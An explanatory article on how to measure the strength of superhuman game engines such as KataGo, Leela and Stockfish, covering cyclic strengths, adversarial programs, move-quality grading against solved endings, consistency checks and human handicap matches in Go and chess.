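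These experiments are weak evidence about full-sized Go because they used 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards. Many of the programs also differed only in the random moves they made when their search didn't reach the end of the game. A deeper search leaves fewer moves to chance, so the strongest of these programs had the least room to differ, which alone would tend to shrink their clusters. The researchers also say the StarCraft result reflects how AlphaStar was trained and may not describe the game itself.

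Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion records of human games from the chess servers Lichess and FICS. They grouped people into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one player. The clusters were largest, and three-way cycles most common, at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

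The method may partly explain the chess result. If two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the score that the Elo formula predicts, and Elo predictions can't contain cycles. Such gaps are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players. Most players have ratings between 1300 and 1700, which is also where the cycles peaked. Averaging a whole band also hides the individual styles that the hypothesis is about.

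Bertrand and colleagues compared individuals instead, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. By their method, the pattern was fully transitive among pairs who had met more than 80 times. In StarCraft II it was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result is better evidence that strong human players rarely form cycles, though it covers only people who play each other very often, not engines.

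### A weak player with a professional's rating

Wang and colleagues trained programs, which they call adversaries, to beat KataGo. They also tested one adversary, without further training, against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another open-source Go program stronger than any human. Even if these two programs were only as good as the world's top player, then rated about 3,830, the adversary's results would imply the following ratings.

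| Opponent | Adversary's result | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo at superhuman settings | Won more than 97% | Above 5,000 |
| Leela Zero | Won 8 of 132 (6.1%) | At least 3,350 |
| ELF OpenGo | Won 5 of 142 (3.5%) | At least 3,250 |
| A weak amateur | Lost | Below the amateur's |

A rating of 3,250 would put the adversary among the world's 250 best players. Five wins are a small sample, but even a true win rate of 1.2% would imply a rating of about 3,060, roughly that of a top-500 player. So chance can't explain the conflict with the last row. KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single rating for the adversary comes close to predicting all its results.

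Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the expectation that comparisons between highly capable players are mostly transitive. It does rule out the simplest version of the spinning top, in which every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. Czarnecki and colleagues had already said that real games don't divide so neatly. They require only that each cluster of players, as a whole, does at least as well as the clusters below it.

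The hypothesis may still hold if KataGo isn't close enough to the tip for it to apply. The very tip has to be narrow, because a perfect player who takes each colour equally often can't lose on average to anyone, and so can't be part of a cycle. Since KataGo can lose to something this weak, it is probably further from perfect play than its rating suggests. But this defence makes the hypothesis much less useful. Nobody can tell how close an engine is to the tip of full-board Go without a perfect player to compare it with, and the rating that made KataGo look close was calculated by assuming transitivity.

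The better defence is that the hypothesis describes typical players, and the adversary is not typical. Czarnecki and colleagues warned that training against a particular opponent may produce a very weak strategy that happens to beat it, and they cited tricks that people found against OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Their board-game experiments were very unlikely to find such a strategy because they never trained one player specifically to beat another. The hypothesis may still be right that cycles are rare among strong players who learned to beat opponents in general, but it does not guarantee that a strong program will beat every weak one.

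The ratings then depend heavily on the method. In a pool of KataGo, a human professional, a weak amateur and the adversary, KataGo's Elo rating would fall the more often it played the adversary. Nash averaging would rate KataGo, the professional and the adversary equal, because they form a cycle, and would put only the amateur lower. Without the adversary, either method would put KataGo alone at the top.

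## Measuring play by the quality of the moves

A program's rating depends on which other players are in the pool. A tester can avoid this by counting the program's bad moves instead of its wins and losses, but then needs a way to recognise a bad move. Computers have worked out perfect play for a few games and many chess endings. Elsewhere, testers usually rely on a stronger engine to judge the moves. If there is no stronger engine, they can still check whether the program's evaluations contradict each other.

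### Solved games and chess endings

Strictly, a move is a mistake if it worsens the result under perfect play, from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss. To count such mistakes, a tester has to know that result before and after every move.

Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007, and Hiroki Takizawa announced a solution to Othello in 2023. Both games are draws with perfect play. A program can use these solutions to play perfectly from the starting position, but the solutions don't list the value of every position that could come up, so grading an ordinary game takes further calculation.

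Awari, a game in which players sow seeds around a board of small pits, is simple enough for a complete table. John Romein and Henri Bal finished one in 2002 and used it to check two of the world's best awari programs. The programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, although people had assumed they were almost perfect (Husna and Müller, *Analysing KATAGO*, 2025).

The exact tables for chess endings are called tablebases. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free set for seven pieces, including the kings.

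Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used tablebases to grade Leela in nine types of ending with three or four pieces. They included only positions in which at least one legal move would spoil the result. They tested a strong network and one that had barely begun to learn, each with and without search. The table totals their results for the 20.6 million four-piece positions.

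| Version of Leela | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early network, no search | 2,061,880 | 10% |
| Early network, 400 search steps | 171,936 | 0.8% |
| Strong network, no search | 47,581 | 0.2% |
| Strong network, 400 search steps | 714 | 0.003% |

With the strong network and 400 search steps, Leela made about one mistake in 29,000 four-piece positions and none in three-piece positions. But four-piece endings are among the simplest positions in chess, and some of the remaining mistakes persisted with much more search. In one position, Leela chose a move that threw away the win until its search had run for about 12,000 steps. Without search, the strong network made more mistakes in kinds of position that are rare within an ending. Its self-play games may have included few of these positions, but Haque and colleagues did not check them.

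Haque (2021) extended the work to five pieces in a thesis with the same title. Husna and Müller report that, in the research on Leela, some five-piece endings were far too hard even for the strongest network with a deep search.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) compared the two engines in endings with three to five pieces, mostly without search. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.5% of winning positions and 1.7% of drawn ones, while Leela made them in 1.3% and 1.1%. But they set Stockfish to a rating of 2,850, which is the top of its adjustable range but below its full strength, and chose a Leela network to match. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which engine plays endings better at full strength.

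### Exact answers in Go

Late in a game of Go, the board often breaks up into small areas that no longer affect one another. A solver can analyse each area exactly and combine the results. Husna and Müller used such a solver to grade KataGo. They started with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each one, White moves first and can win by half a point, so a single mistake loses the game. They also used versions of these problems with clearer boundaries between the areas, positions from perfect play in nine problems, and simplified versions of a tenth. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a correct move.

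| Positions | Number | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Problems with clearer boundaries | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| Positions from perfect play | 126 | 94% | 98% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The larger sets are easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, whereas the original problems have only one or two. Husna and Müller also had KataGo, using 500 visits per move, play against the solver. KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of the games that began with positions from perfect play, and in all of those that began with the simplified versions.

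More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the number of visits from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits, nearly all of which went to a losing move. In another, it found a winning move with a short search but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. KataGo gave the winning and losing moves similar chances of success, so its own evaluations didn't reveal the mistake.

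Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems depend on tiny differences between moves, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary games. But the errors show that a program far stronger than any professional can misplay an endgame that a much older method solves exactly.

Solvers can also prove the answers to many life-and-death problems, in which one player tries to save a group and the other tries to capture it. The solver in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies which part of the board matters and skips the opponent's moves elsewhere. It counts a group as safe only if the opponent couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. It solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun within five minutes each. An older method solved 11.

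Shih and colleagues studied seven of the solved problems closely, and in two of them a solver's answer differed from the book's. In one, the solver's move saves the group but keeps less territory, so the book rejects it. In the other, the book gives a single correct move, but the solver proved that a second move also works, and that proof doesn't rely on an engine's judgement. The researchers chose these two problems because of the disagreement, so two in seven isn't an estimate of how often the book is incomplete.

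### A stronger engine as judge

In positions that haven't been solved, people usually judge moves with a strong engine. Chess engines traditionally express their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so a score of +100 means an advantage worth about one pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is the evaluation after the engine's preferred move minus the evaluation after the move played, both from the mover's side. If the preferred move leads to +50 and the move played leads to −30, the loss is 80. Averaging the losses over a player's moves gives the average centipawn loss, where lower is better.

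Losing 100 centipawns matters a lot in a level position and hardly at all when a player is a queen ahead. Chess sites therefore often report "accuracy" on a scale from 0 to 100. Lichess first converts an evaluation of *x* centipawns into a winning percentage *W*, using a curve fitted to human games, and then grades each move by how much the percentage drops:

$$W=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368x}},\qquad \text{accuracy}=103.17\,e^{-0.0435\,(W_{\text{before}}-W_{\text{after}})}-3.17$$

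A move that takes a player from 0 to −100 centipawns lowers *W* from 50% to 41% and gets an accuracy of about 66. A move from +900 to +800 loses the same amount but gets about 94. Other sites use different formulas, so accuracy figures from different sites aren't comparable.

In 2011, Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth proposed a way to turn the quality of a player's moves into an Elo rating, which they called an intrinsic rating. They model how likely a player is to choose each move, given how much worse it is than the best one. If $p_0$ is the probability of choosing the judge's favourite move, the probability of choosing move *i* is

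$$p_i=p_0^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is how much worse move *i* is than the best move, in pawns, scaled down when one side is far ahead. The player's sensitivity to small differences is measured by *s* (lower means more sensitive), and *c* measures consistency, mainly in avoiding larger errors. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, which determines $p_0$.

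For example, suppose a position has three legal moves, and the second and third are 0.1 and 0.4 pawns worse than the best. A player with *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5 would choose the three moves about 65%, 31% and 4% of the time. If *s* were 0.05, the figures would be about 73%, 27% and less than 1%.

Regan and Haworth fitted *s* and *c* to tournament games between players of known ratings to find how the two numbers change with Elo. They could then estimate anyone's rating from a record of their moves, whatever the results of the games, and so compare players who never met. They used this method to test whether a given Elo rating had come to mean weaker play over the decades, and found little or no sign that it had. People have also used engine judgments of move quality to study how accurately someone must play to win with an extra rook, and how human play has changed since programs became stronger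 than humans.

### How far to trust the judge

An intrinsic rating doesn't depend on the player's opponents, but it isn't an absolute measure of strength, because it depends on the judge and because Regan and Haworth tied the scale to human Elo ratings. Giving an engine a rating of 3,600 on this scale would mean extrapolating far beyond the ratings of the players used to fit it.

An engine that sometimes misjudges moves can still be used to compare human players. If it is wrong about equally often for each player, its errors add noise but don't favour anyone. In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko ranked the world chess champions by the quality of their moves, using Crafty, an engine rated lower than many of them. They later concluded that a stronger engine or a deeper search was unlikely to reverse the order of champions whose scores differed clearly.

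Comparing a player's moves with a judge's no longer works when the player is about as good as the judge. Suppose the judge prefers a wrong move in 1% of positions. That makes little difference to the score of a human who errs in 20% of positions. But the judge would mark a perfect player wrong in 1% of positions and a copy of itself wrong in none, so the better player would get the worse score.

In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) used an engine much stronger than any human to judge more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 professional games. They also had an engine of roughly human strength choose a move in each position. The professionals' moves that differed from the weaker engine's choices weren't necessarily worse, and they tended to be better when the player was behind. Agreement with an engine of similar strength is therefore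 a poor measure of a move's quality, and only engines of about their own strength are available to judge today's best programs.

Giving the program that judges the moves more time helps, but its evaluations can keep changing. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports on a set of opening analyses for small-board Go that grew by about 70%. Most of the main lines rated as drawn in the older version were still rated as drawn, but some evaluations deep in the analysis changed from winning to losing.

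Checking one engine's evaluations with a second engine is useful only if the two make different mistakes. Stockfish 19 and Leela may agree on an evaluation simply because Stockfish learned it from Leela's network. KataGo's evaluations of its own games are even less reliable. In the games it lost to the adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained, it would rate most of the moves that led to defeat as good, because its own search chose them.

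Even a perfect judge would miss part of what makes a move good. In a drawn position, one move that keeps the draw may set the opponent a difficult problem while another lets them draw easily. A player who wants to win should prefer the first, and might sensibly choose a theoretically losing move if the refutation is too hard for the opponent to find. A player can also keep a theoretical win at every move but make no progress, and end up with a draw under the rule that allows one after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues counted all win-preserving moves as correct, and left open how often Leela would run into this rule.

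Average centipawn loss also depends on the kind of game. A player who trades pieces quickly and agrees to a draw may have a lower average loss than one who wins a complicated fight, because the first player had fewer chances to make mistakes.

### Checking whether an engine contradicts itself

Researchers can prove that an engine has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for groups of positions whose true values must be related in a known way. If the engine's evaluations don't fit that relation, at least one of them must be wrong.

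The simplest case is two positions that must have the same value *v*. If the engine gives them the evaluations *a* and *b*, then

$$|a-v|+|b-v|\ \geq\ |a-b|$$

The two errors together are at least as large as the disagreement, so at least one of the evaluations is off by at least half of it. This holds even if we don't know *v*.

Fluri and colleagues used four checks in chess:

- Swapping the colours, flipping the board and changing whose turn it is should leave the evaluation the same for the player to move.
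- Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't matter if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the game.
- Playing the engine's recommended move shouldn't change the value either. If it does, the recommendation or one of the evaluations is wrong.

They tested Leela with 400 search steps on 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games and, for the rotations and reflections, on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

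| Check | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some involved blunders that a beginner could recognise. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

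Leela became more consistent with more search, though slowly. Eight times as many search steps reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions that caused the largest disagreements. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The failure rate therefore depends on how the tester picks the positions, so a single percentage can't measure strength.

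The checks can prove that an engine makes errors, but passing them doesn't show that it makes few or that it is any good. A program that rated every position as exactly level would pass all four. A real engine could also make the same mistake in a position and its mirror image, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

### Later tests of Stockfish and language models

Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in Stockfish too. So did Manuel Méndez and colleagues, in a 2023 study that had Stockfish look only 10 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one player). Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced those results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), then changed the conditions. They argued that 10 half-moves was far too shallow, and the four titled players they interviewed agreed.

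When Stockfish searched 20 half-moves ahead on 21,000 positions from real games, its evaluations of mirrored positions almost never differed by more than 30 centipawns, though some large differences remained. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, it put White ahead by 0.66 pawns, but with the colours swapped it put Black ahead by 2.17. The two evaluations stabilised and agreed once the search went beyond about 25 half-moves. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, Martin and colleagues always found a depth beyond which the evaluations no longer contradicted each other.

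They traced many of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, which affects which branches the search skips. At a depth of 20, using matching orders completely removed only about 10% of the differences in random positions and 5% in positions from real games, though many of the remaining differences became small. At a depth of 10, it removed 95% and about 65%, respectively.

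Martin and colleagues call this behaviour "a feature, not a bug". That is reasonable for a developer, since forcing the orders to match would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. But if Stockfish gives two different values to the same position, at least one is wrong at that depth, whatever the cause. Matching the orders would make the values agree without making either more accurate, and the test would then miss the error.

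*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied similar checks to six language models from late 2025, five of them without step-by-step reasoning. Each model was given 500 pairs of pawnless positions, in which one position was the other rotated by 180 degrees. The best model's two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs. The models often declared the rotated positions illegal, for instance because they misread the board as having two kings of the same colour.

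These models were much weaker at chess than Stockfish, so Hu and colleagues could also measure the models' accuracy by comparing their evaluations with Stockfish's. Without the rotations, the ranking by consistency matched the ranking by accuracy, except that the top two models swapped places. This suggests that consistency can be a rough guide to accuracy when there is no better judge, although six models are a small sample. Fluri and colleagues found that the link does not always hold among superhuman chess engines, where such a guide would be most useful.

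## Measuring the gap with handicaps

A handicap match directly tests how far an engine is ahead of people, which checking its moves for mistakes doesn't show. The organiser gives the human a head start and adjusts it until the two sides score about equally. The final head start measures the gap in stones or pieces, so human and engine ratings don't have to be on the same scale.

A head start also makes each game more informative. Suppose one player scores a fraction *p* over *n* games without draws. The standard error of the rating gap, which is its typical error from chance alone, is about

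$$\frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

After 100 games without draws, the standard error of the estimated Elo difference is about 35 points if the players score equally and 175 points if one of them scores 99%. The right handicap reduces this error by bringing the score of a lopsided match closer to even.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He took Black and started each game with two stones on the board. He lost the first game and won the next two.

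| Date | Winner | Moves | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 19 July | Shin | 290 | 4.5 points |
| 21 July | Shin | 221 | 11.5 points |

Shin also had far more time. He got five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. The rules barred KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns, so it could have used at most about 37 minutes in the last game, which took 3 hours and 20 minutes. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to 이's *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (2026). Go Magic's online course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the stones and extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

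In the first game, Shin hadn't prepared for KataGo's reply on the third move, and he said afterwards that he had felt like asking to start again. He had hoped to be about 13 points ahead in the middle of the game and to hold on from there. He avoided fighting, but his lead slowly shrank. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, describes his 90th move as a slight slip that KataGo punished at once. Shin then had to capture a white group in the centre to stay in the game, and he couldn't. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that he resigned after 245 moves. The rules allowed him to resign only once he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

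For the second game, Shin prepared an opening that would use up much of the board, a long and complicated sequence called the "flying dagger" that professionals know well. The stronger player has little chance to gain points while both sides follow a known sequence, and has less open space to catch up in afterwards. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and that Shin at one point thought he would lose. He then played the endgame accurately and won by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that this was the first time a professional had beaten KataGo in an official two-stone game.

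The third game was quieter. KataGo opened differently, and Shin again avoided fights and took territory. From the 80th move, he built a large area between the top edge and the centre. Throughout the game, an engine estimated his chance of winning at 99% or higher.

Estimates of the value of two stones range from 17 to 19 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), relaying the Korean news agency Yonhap, puts Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of about 21 points. Moving first in an even game is worth about 7 points, so White gets a bonus of about that size. A player who passes on the first turn goes from 7 points ahead to 7 behind, so a turn is worth about 14. With two black stones on the board and White to move, Black has the usual 7-point advantage plus a free turn worth 14.

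If Shin started 18.5 points ahead each time, KataGo made up 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. Shin may have needed a head start of more than 7 to 14 points to win, because a player who is comfortably ahead will give up a few points to make a position safe, and with a smaller lead he would have had to take more risks.

### Why the result surprised people

Many people had expected KataGo to win. It had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at two stones, and before the match people in the Go world thought even one win for Shin would be a success, according to Korean reports relayed by 观察者网. Wang and colleagues also estimated that KataGo at 512 visits is more than 600 Elo points stronger than the best human, and four graphics cards can search far more than 512 visits in 20 seconds.

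A 600-point Elo lead and a two-stone gap can both be right, because Elo depends on how often a player wins, while a handicap depends on how many points that player can gain on the board. Suppose a program always beat Shin by exactly one point. Its Elo lead over him would have no upper limit, but it would lose if it gave him two stones. Strong players also make fewer and smaller mistakes, so a fixed head start decides more of their games. One stone should therefore be worth more Elo points between professionals than between beginners.

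Three games are also too few to show that two stones is the exact handicap at which Shin and KataGo are equal. A player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about 26% of the time. The match does show that Shin, with two stones and a large time advantage, can both beat KataGo and lose to it.

### More stones in faster games

Three months earlier, an event called "Code Name: BlueSpot" had tried larger handicaps. Professionals played an AI program in an open test in April 2026, with cash incentives for the humans and a change of handicap after each game. xela (2026), in *Code Name*, a discussion on a Go forum, gives these results:

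| Handicap | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stones | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 stones | 1 | 1 |
| 5 stones | 3 | 1 |
| 6 stones | 2 | 2 |

Each game had a main time of five minutes, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. At that speed, the break-even handicap seems to have been around four or five stones, but seven games are too few to be sure, and the humans even did better at four stones than at five. The July match suggests a much smaller gap. The slower games are an obvious reason, but Shin is also stronger than other professionals, and the two programs may not have been equally good. Before the April test, xela had expected three or four stones, based on 2024 games between KataGo and the Japanese professional Nakane.

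Long before AlphaGo, Go players were guessing how many handicap stones a top professional would need against God, meaning a player who never makes a mistake. The usual answer was about three. According to one forum member's recollection, Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, said the result would be uncertain with two stones, he would be fairly sure of winning with three, and he would bet his life on four.

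If three stones is correct and KataGo can give Shin two, KataGo is only about one stone from perfect play. But the three-stone guess is too weak to support that conclusion. The players who made it had never faced an opponent clearly better than themselves, and they may well have underestimated how much there was left to learn.

The number of stones a perfect player could give a person is not fully defined, because it depends partly on how well the player understands human mistakes. White starts a handicap game in a theoretically lost position. Every move loses against the best replies, so White can't choose between moves by asking which one wins under perfect play. White could try to lose by as few points as possible, or could set traps that cost extra points if Black sees through them. Traps will often work better against a person, even though they are worse against a perfect opponent.

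### Leela at piece odds

In chess, the stronger side gives "odds" by starting without a piece. Volunteers have adapted Leela to play this way, and the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs several versions on Lichess from his home computers. These versions had played more than a million games by December 2025. The table lists some of their best-documented results. In "queen for knight", Leela starts without its queen and the opponent starts without a knight.

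| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet (very fast) | Drawn match |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |
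| Players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |

In December 2024, Awonder Liang played one of the first major handicap matches, taking knight odds from the engine Leela. Kaufman (2024) noted beforehand in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* that Liang, with a FIDE rating of 2,687, was the highest-rated player on record to take knight odds from an engine. The first side to win six games would win the match. Play started at ten minutes each plus five seconds a move, and Liang could ask for a different time limit after every two games. Leela won the match, but Liang won one game and drew another at the original time limit, and drew two at eight minutes plus three seconds.

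Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, won two games, drew five and lost seven even with an extra rook. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he had expected the rook to help him much more than the knight did. The two scores imply that Leela was about 340 Elo points ahead of him at knight odds and 130 at rook odds. The difference of about 210 points is only a rough estimate of how much more the rook helped, because the matches were short, Leela had a faster graphics card in the rook match, and Nakamura had White in eight of that match's fourteen games.

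The strongest evidence from slow chess comes from a tournament at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. The players were rated from 1,900 to 2,463 and could win prize money for wins and draws. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on one graphics card. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The opponents' average rating was 2,166, so Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives Leela a performance rating of 2,321, above the 2,300 required for the title of FIDE Master.

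The statistical uncertainty is about 110 points in either direction. The 2,321 figure may also be too low because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. Leela Chess Zero estimates that an international master rated about 2,400 would score 50% against Leela at rook odds in classical chess. For knight odds, the estimate is about 2,600, the level of a strong grandmaster. The tournament provides much less support for the knight-odds estimate, since Leela played only two games at those odds, winning both.

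The queen-for-knight contest in early 2026 tested much faster play. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. At first the main time limit was three minutes with no added time, and Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Three grandmasters tried this version, and only Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2,700, finished ahead. The international master Felix Xie was the runner-up, losing 32–25.

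In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote that a grandmaster should reliably crush AlphaZero if it played without its queen. That is no longer a safe claim about the best odds programs in very fast games, since Nakamura only drew his match at queen odds. In blitz, a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even with an extra queen, according to the Leela Chess Zero project. A typical grandmaster is stronger than that and should still win more games than they lose, but perhaps not reliably enough to be said to crush the program.

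Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are probably still right about classical chess. Leela is about level with an international master in classical games when it starts without a rook, and a queen is a much bigger handicap. Their claim was also about AlphaZero, which had learned to play against equals with all the pieces on the board. It would probably do much worse without its queen than a program trained to play with that handicap.

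### Tuning a program to its opponent

An engine that assumes its opponent will find the best reply plays well in an even game but badly when it is a rook behind, because under that assumption every move loses. To win, it needs the opponent to make mistakes, so it should look for positions where mistakes are likely.

Suppose Leela has two moves. The safe move keeps it a rook behind and gives it an expected score of 10%. The risky move makes the game level if the opponent misses a tactic, but loses another piece and the game if the opponent spots it. Against an opponent that misses the tactic 40% of the time, the risky move has an expected score of 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, so it is better. Against an engine that misses it only 5% of the time, the risky move has an expected score of 2.5%, so it is worse. The risky move is the right choice only if this opponent would miss the tactic more than 20% of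 the time.

Leela's odds networks learn from games played at a handicap, and their developers tune them to score well against opponents of human strength. In the discussion that Kaufman started, Uri Blass gave the example of a losing position where the program can either give away a rook or allow a forced checkmate. He expected ordinary engines to give away the rook, since that delays the loss, and the odds version of Leela to allow the checkmate in case the opponent misses it. Caleb Bash added that the developers had to limit Leela's search to keep this style of play. A longer search would probably find the refutations of Leela's own traps and stop it from setting them.

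People disagree about how much of Leela's success comes from exploiting human weaknesses. After Nakamura's rook-odds match, one forum member wrote that the program plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, and that this would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being down 9 units of material to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. He said tests showed that Leela's odds versions are far better than normal engines at giving odds to programs trained to imitate people, and that their advantage against traditional engines was probably smaller but still clear.

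Kaufman's tests suggest that both are partly right. If the odds versions also do better against traditional engines, some of their skill is in playing well when behind, and if they gain even more against human-like programs, some of it depends on how people play.

The engine that can give people the largest handicap isn't necessarily the strongest in even games. Limiting the search usually makes an engine weaker, yet it helps Leela give odds. In Go, KataGo learns mostly from games between equals, so a program trained to give stones to professionals might be able to give Shin more than two. If so, the July match could understate what Go programs can do against people, even if it accurately measures what KataGo did.

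### What a handicap measures

The gap depends heavily on how long the players have to think. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2,909 in blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, but only 2,321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the difference of nearly 600 points to the extra time and notes that standard estimates of the effect are closer to 500. But the opponents in Jerusalem were also much weaker. Against the titled players there, Leela's performance rating was 2,417, which reduces the difference to about 490 points. So the results don't clearly show that time matters more in odds games than in ordinary ones.

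Even one extra second per move can matter. In the queen-for-knight contest, Leela's performance was over 100 points higher at the faster time limits, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Games that the humans won took more than 70 moves on average, so an extra second per move added over a minute to their initial three. Practice explains some of the humans' better results in slower games, because most of those games came later, when the players knew the program better. Xiong lost more than he won on his first day, and said that earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped.

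A handicap also isn't worth a fixed number of rating points. If it were, Leela's performance rating would be about the same against any opponent. In Jerusalem it was 2,417 against titled players and, by subtraction, about 2,210 against everyone else. Leela Chess Zero reports that this pattern is normal for the odds versions because they will repeat moves when they are behind, which lets weaker players take an easy draw. The Jerusalem results don't fit that explanation well, since the titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others only 3 of 14. With so few games, the whole difference in ratings could be chance.

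Easy draws are still a problem. After Kaufman reported Nakamura's defeat, a forum member with a Lichess rating of 2,082 posted three draws against the same version of Leela. He had an extra rook each time, kept the position closed, and in the longer games mostly moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn. Nakamura drew only five of his fourteen games, but that doesn't make the forum member the better player, because Nakamura was trying to win and the forum member was playing for a draw.

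A head start also changes how people play. Shin used the flying dagger to fill up the board because he was already ahead, and he avoided fights he might have welcomed in an even game. In Jerusalem, the humans who won simplified into winning endgames, and none had a Lichess accuracy below 97%. Some who lost had accuracies of 90–92%. Taking odds from an engine is therefore partly a separate skill, that of protecting a lead without making a serious mistake.

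Handicaps also lack a consistent unit. Beginners learn that a knight is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Leela Chess Zero's estimates for odds games are about 3, 4 and 8, where 1 is the value of removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop. Handicaps also work as a measure only if the opponent plays normally. Someone who knows the right weakness can beat a top Go program even while giving it nine stones.

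Despite these problems, handicaps provide a direct comparison with people, which engine ratings can't. A long series of handicap games would produce wins for both sides, so testers wouldn't need the chain of other programs that Wang and colleagues used to link KataGo to professionals. Kaufman reports that programs that imitate humans do about as well with a head start as people of the same strength. If that holds up, testers could use such programs to find roughly the right handicap and use human games only to check it.

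Handicap games can also show progress after games on equal terms no longer do. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, when its work on odds games began, about two years before the Jerusalem tournament, nobody imagined that Leela would beat grandmasters by wide margins at rook odds in rapid games. A match on equal terms would have looked almost the same at the beginning and end of that period, with Leela winning or drawing nearly every game.

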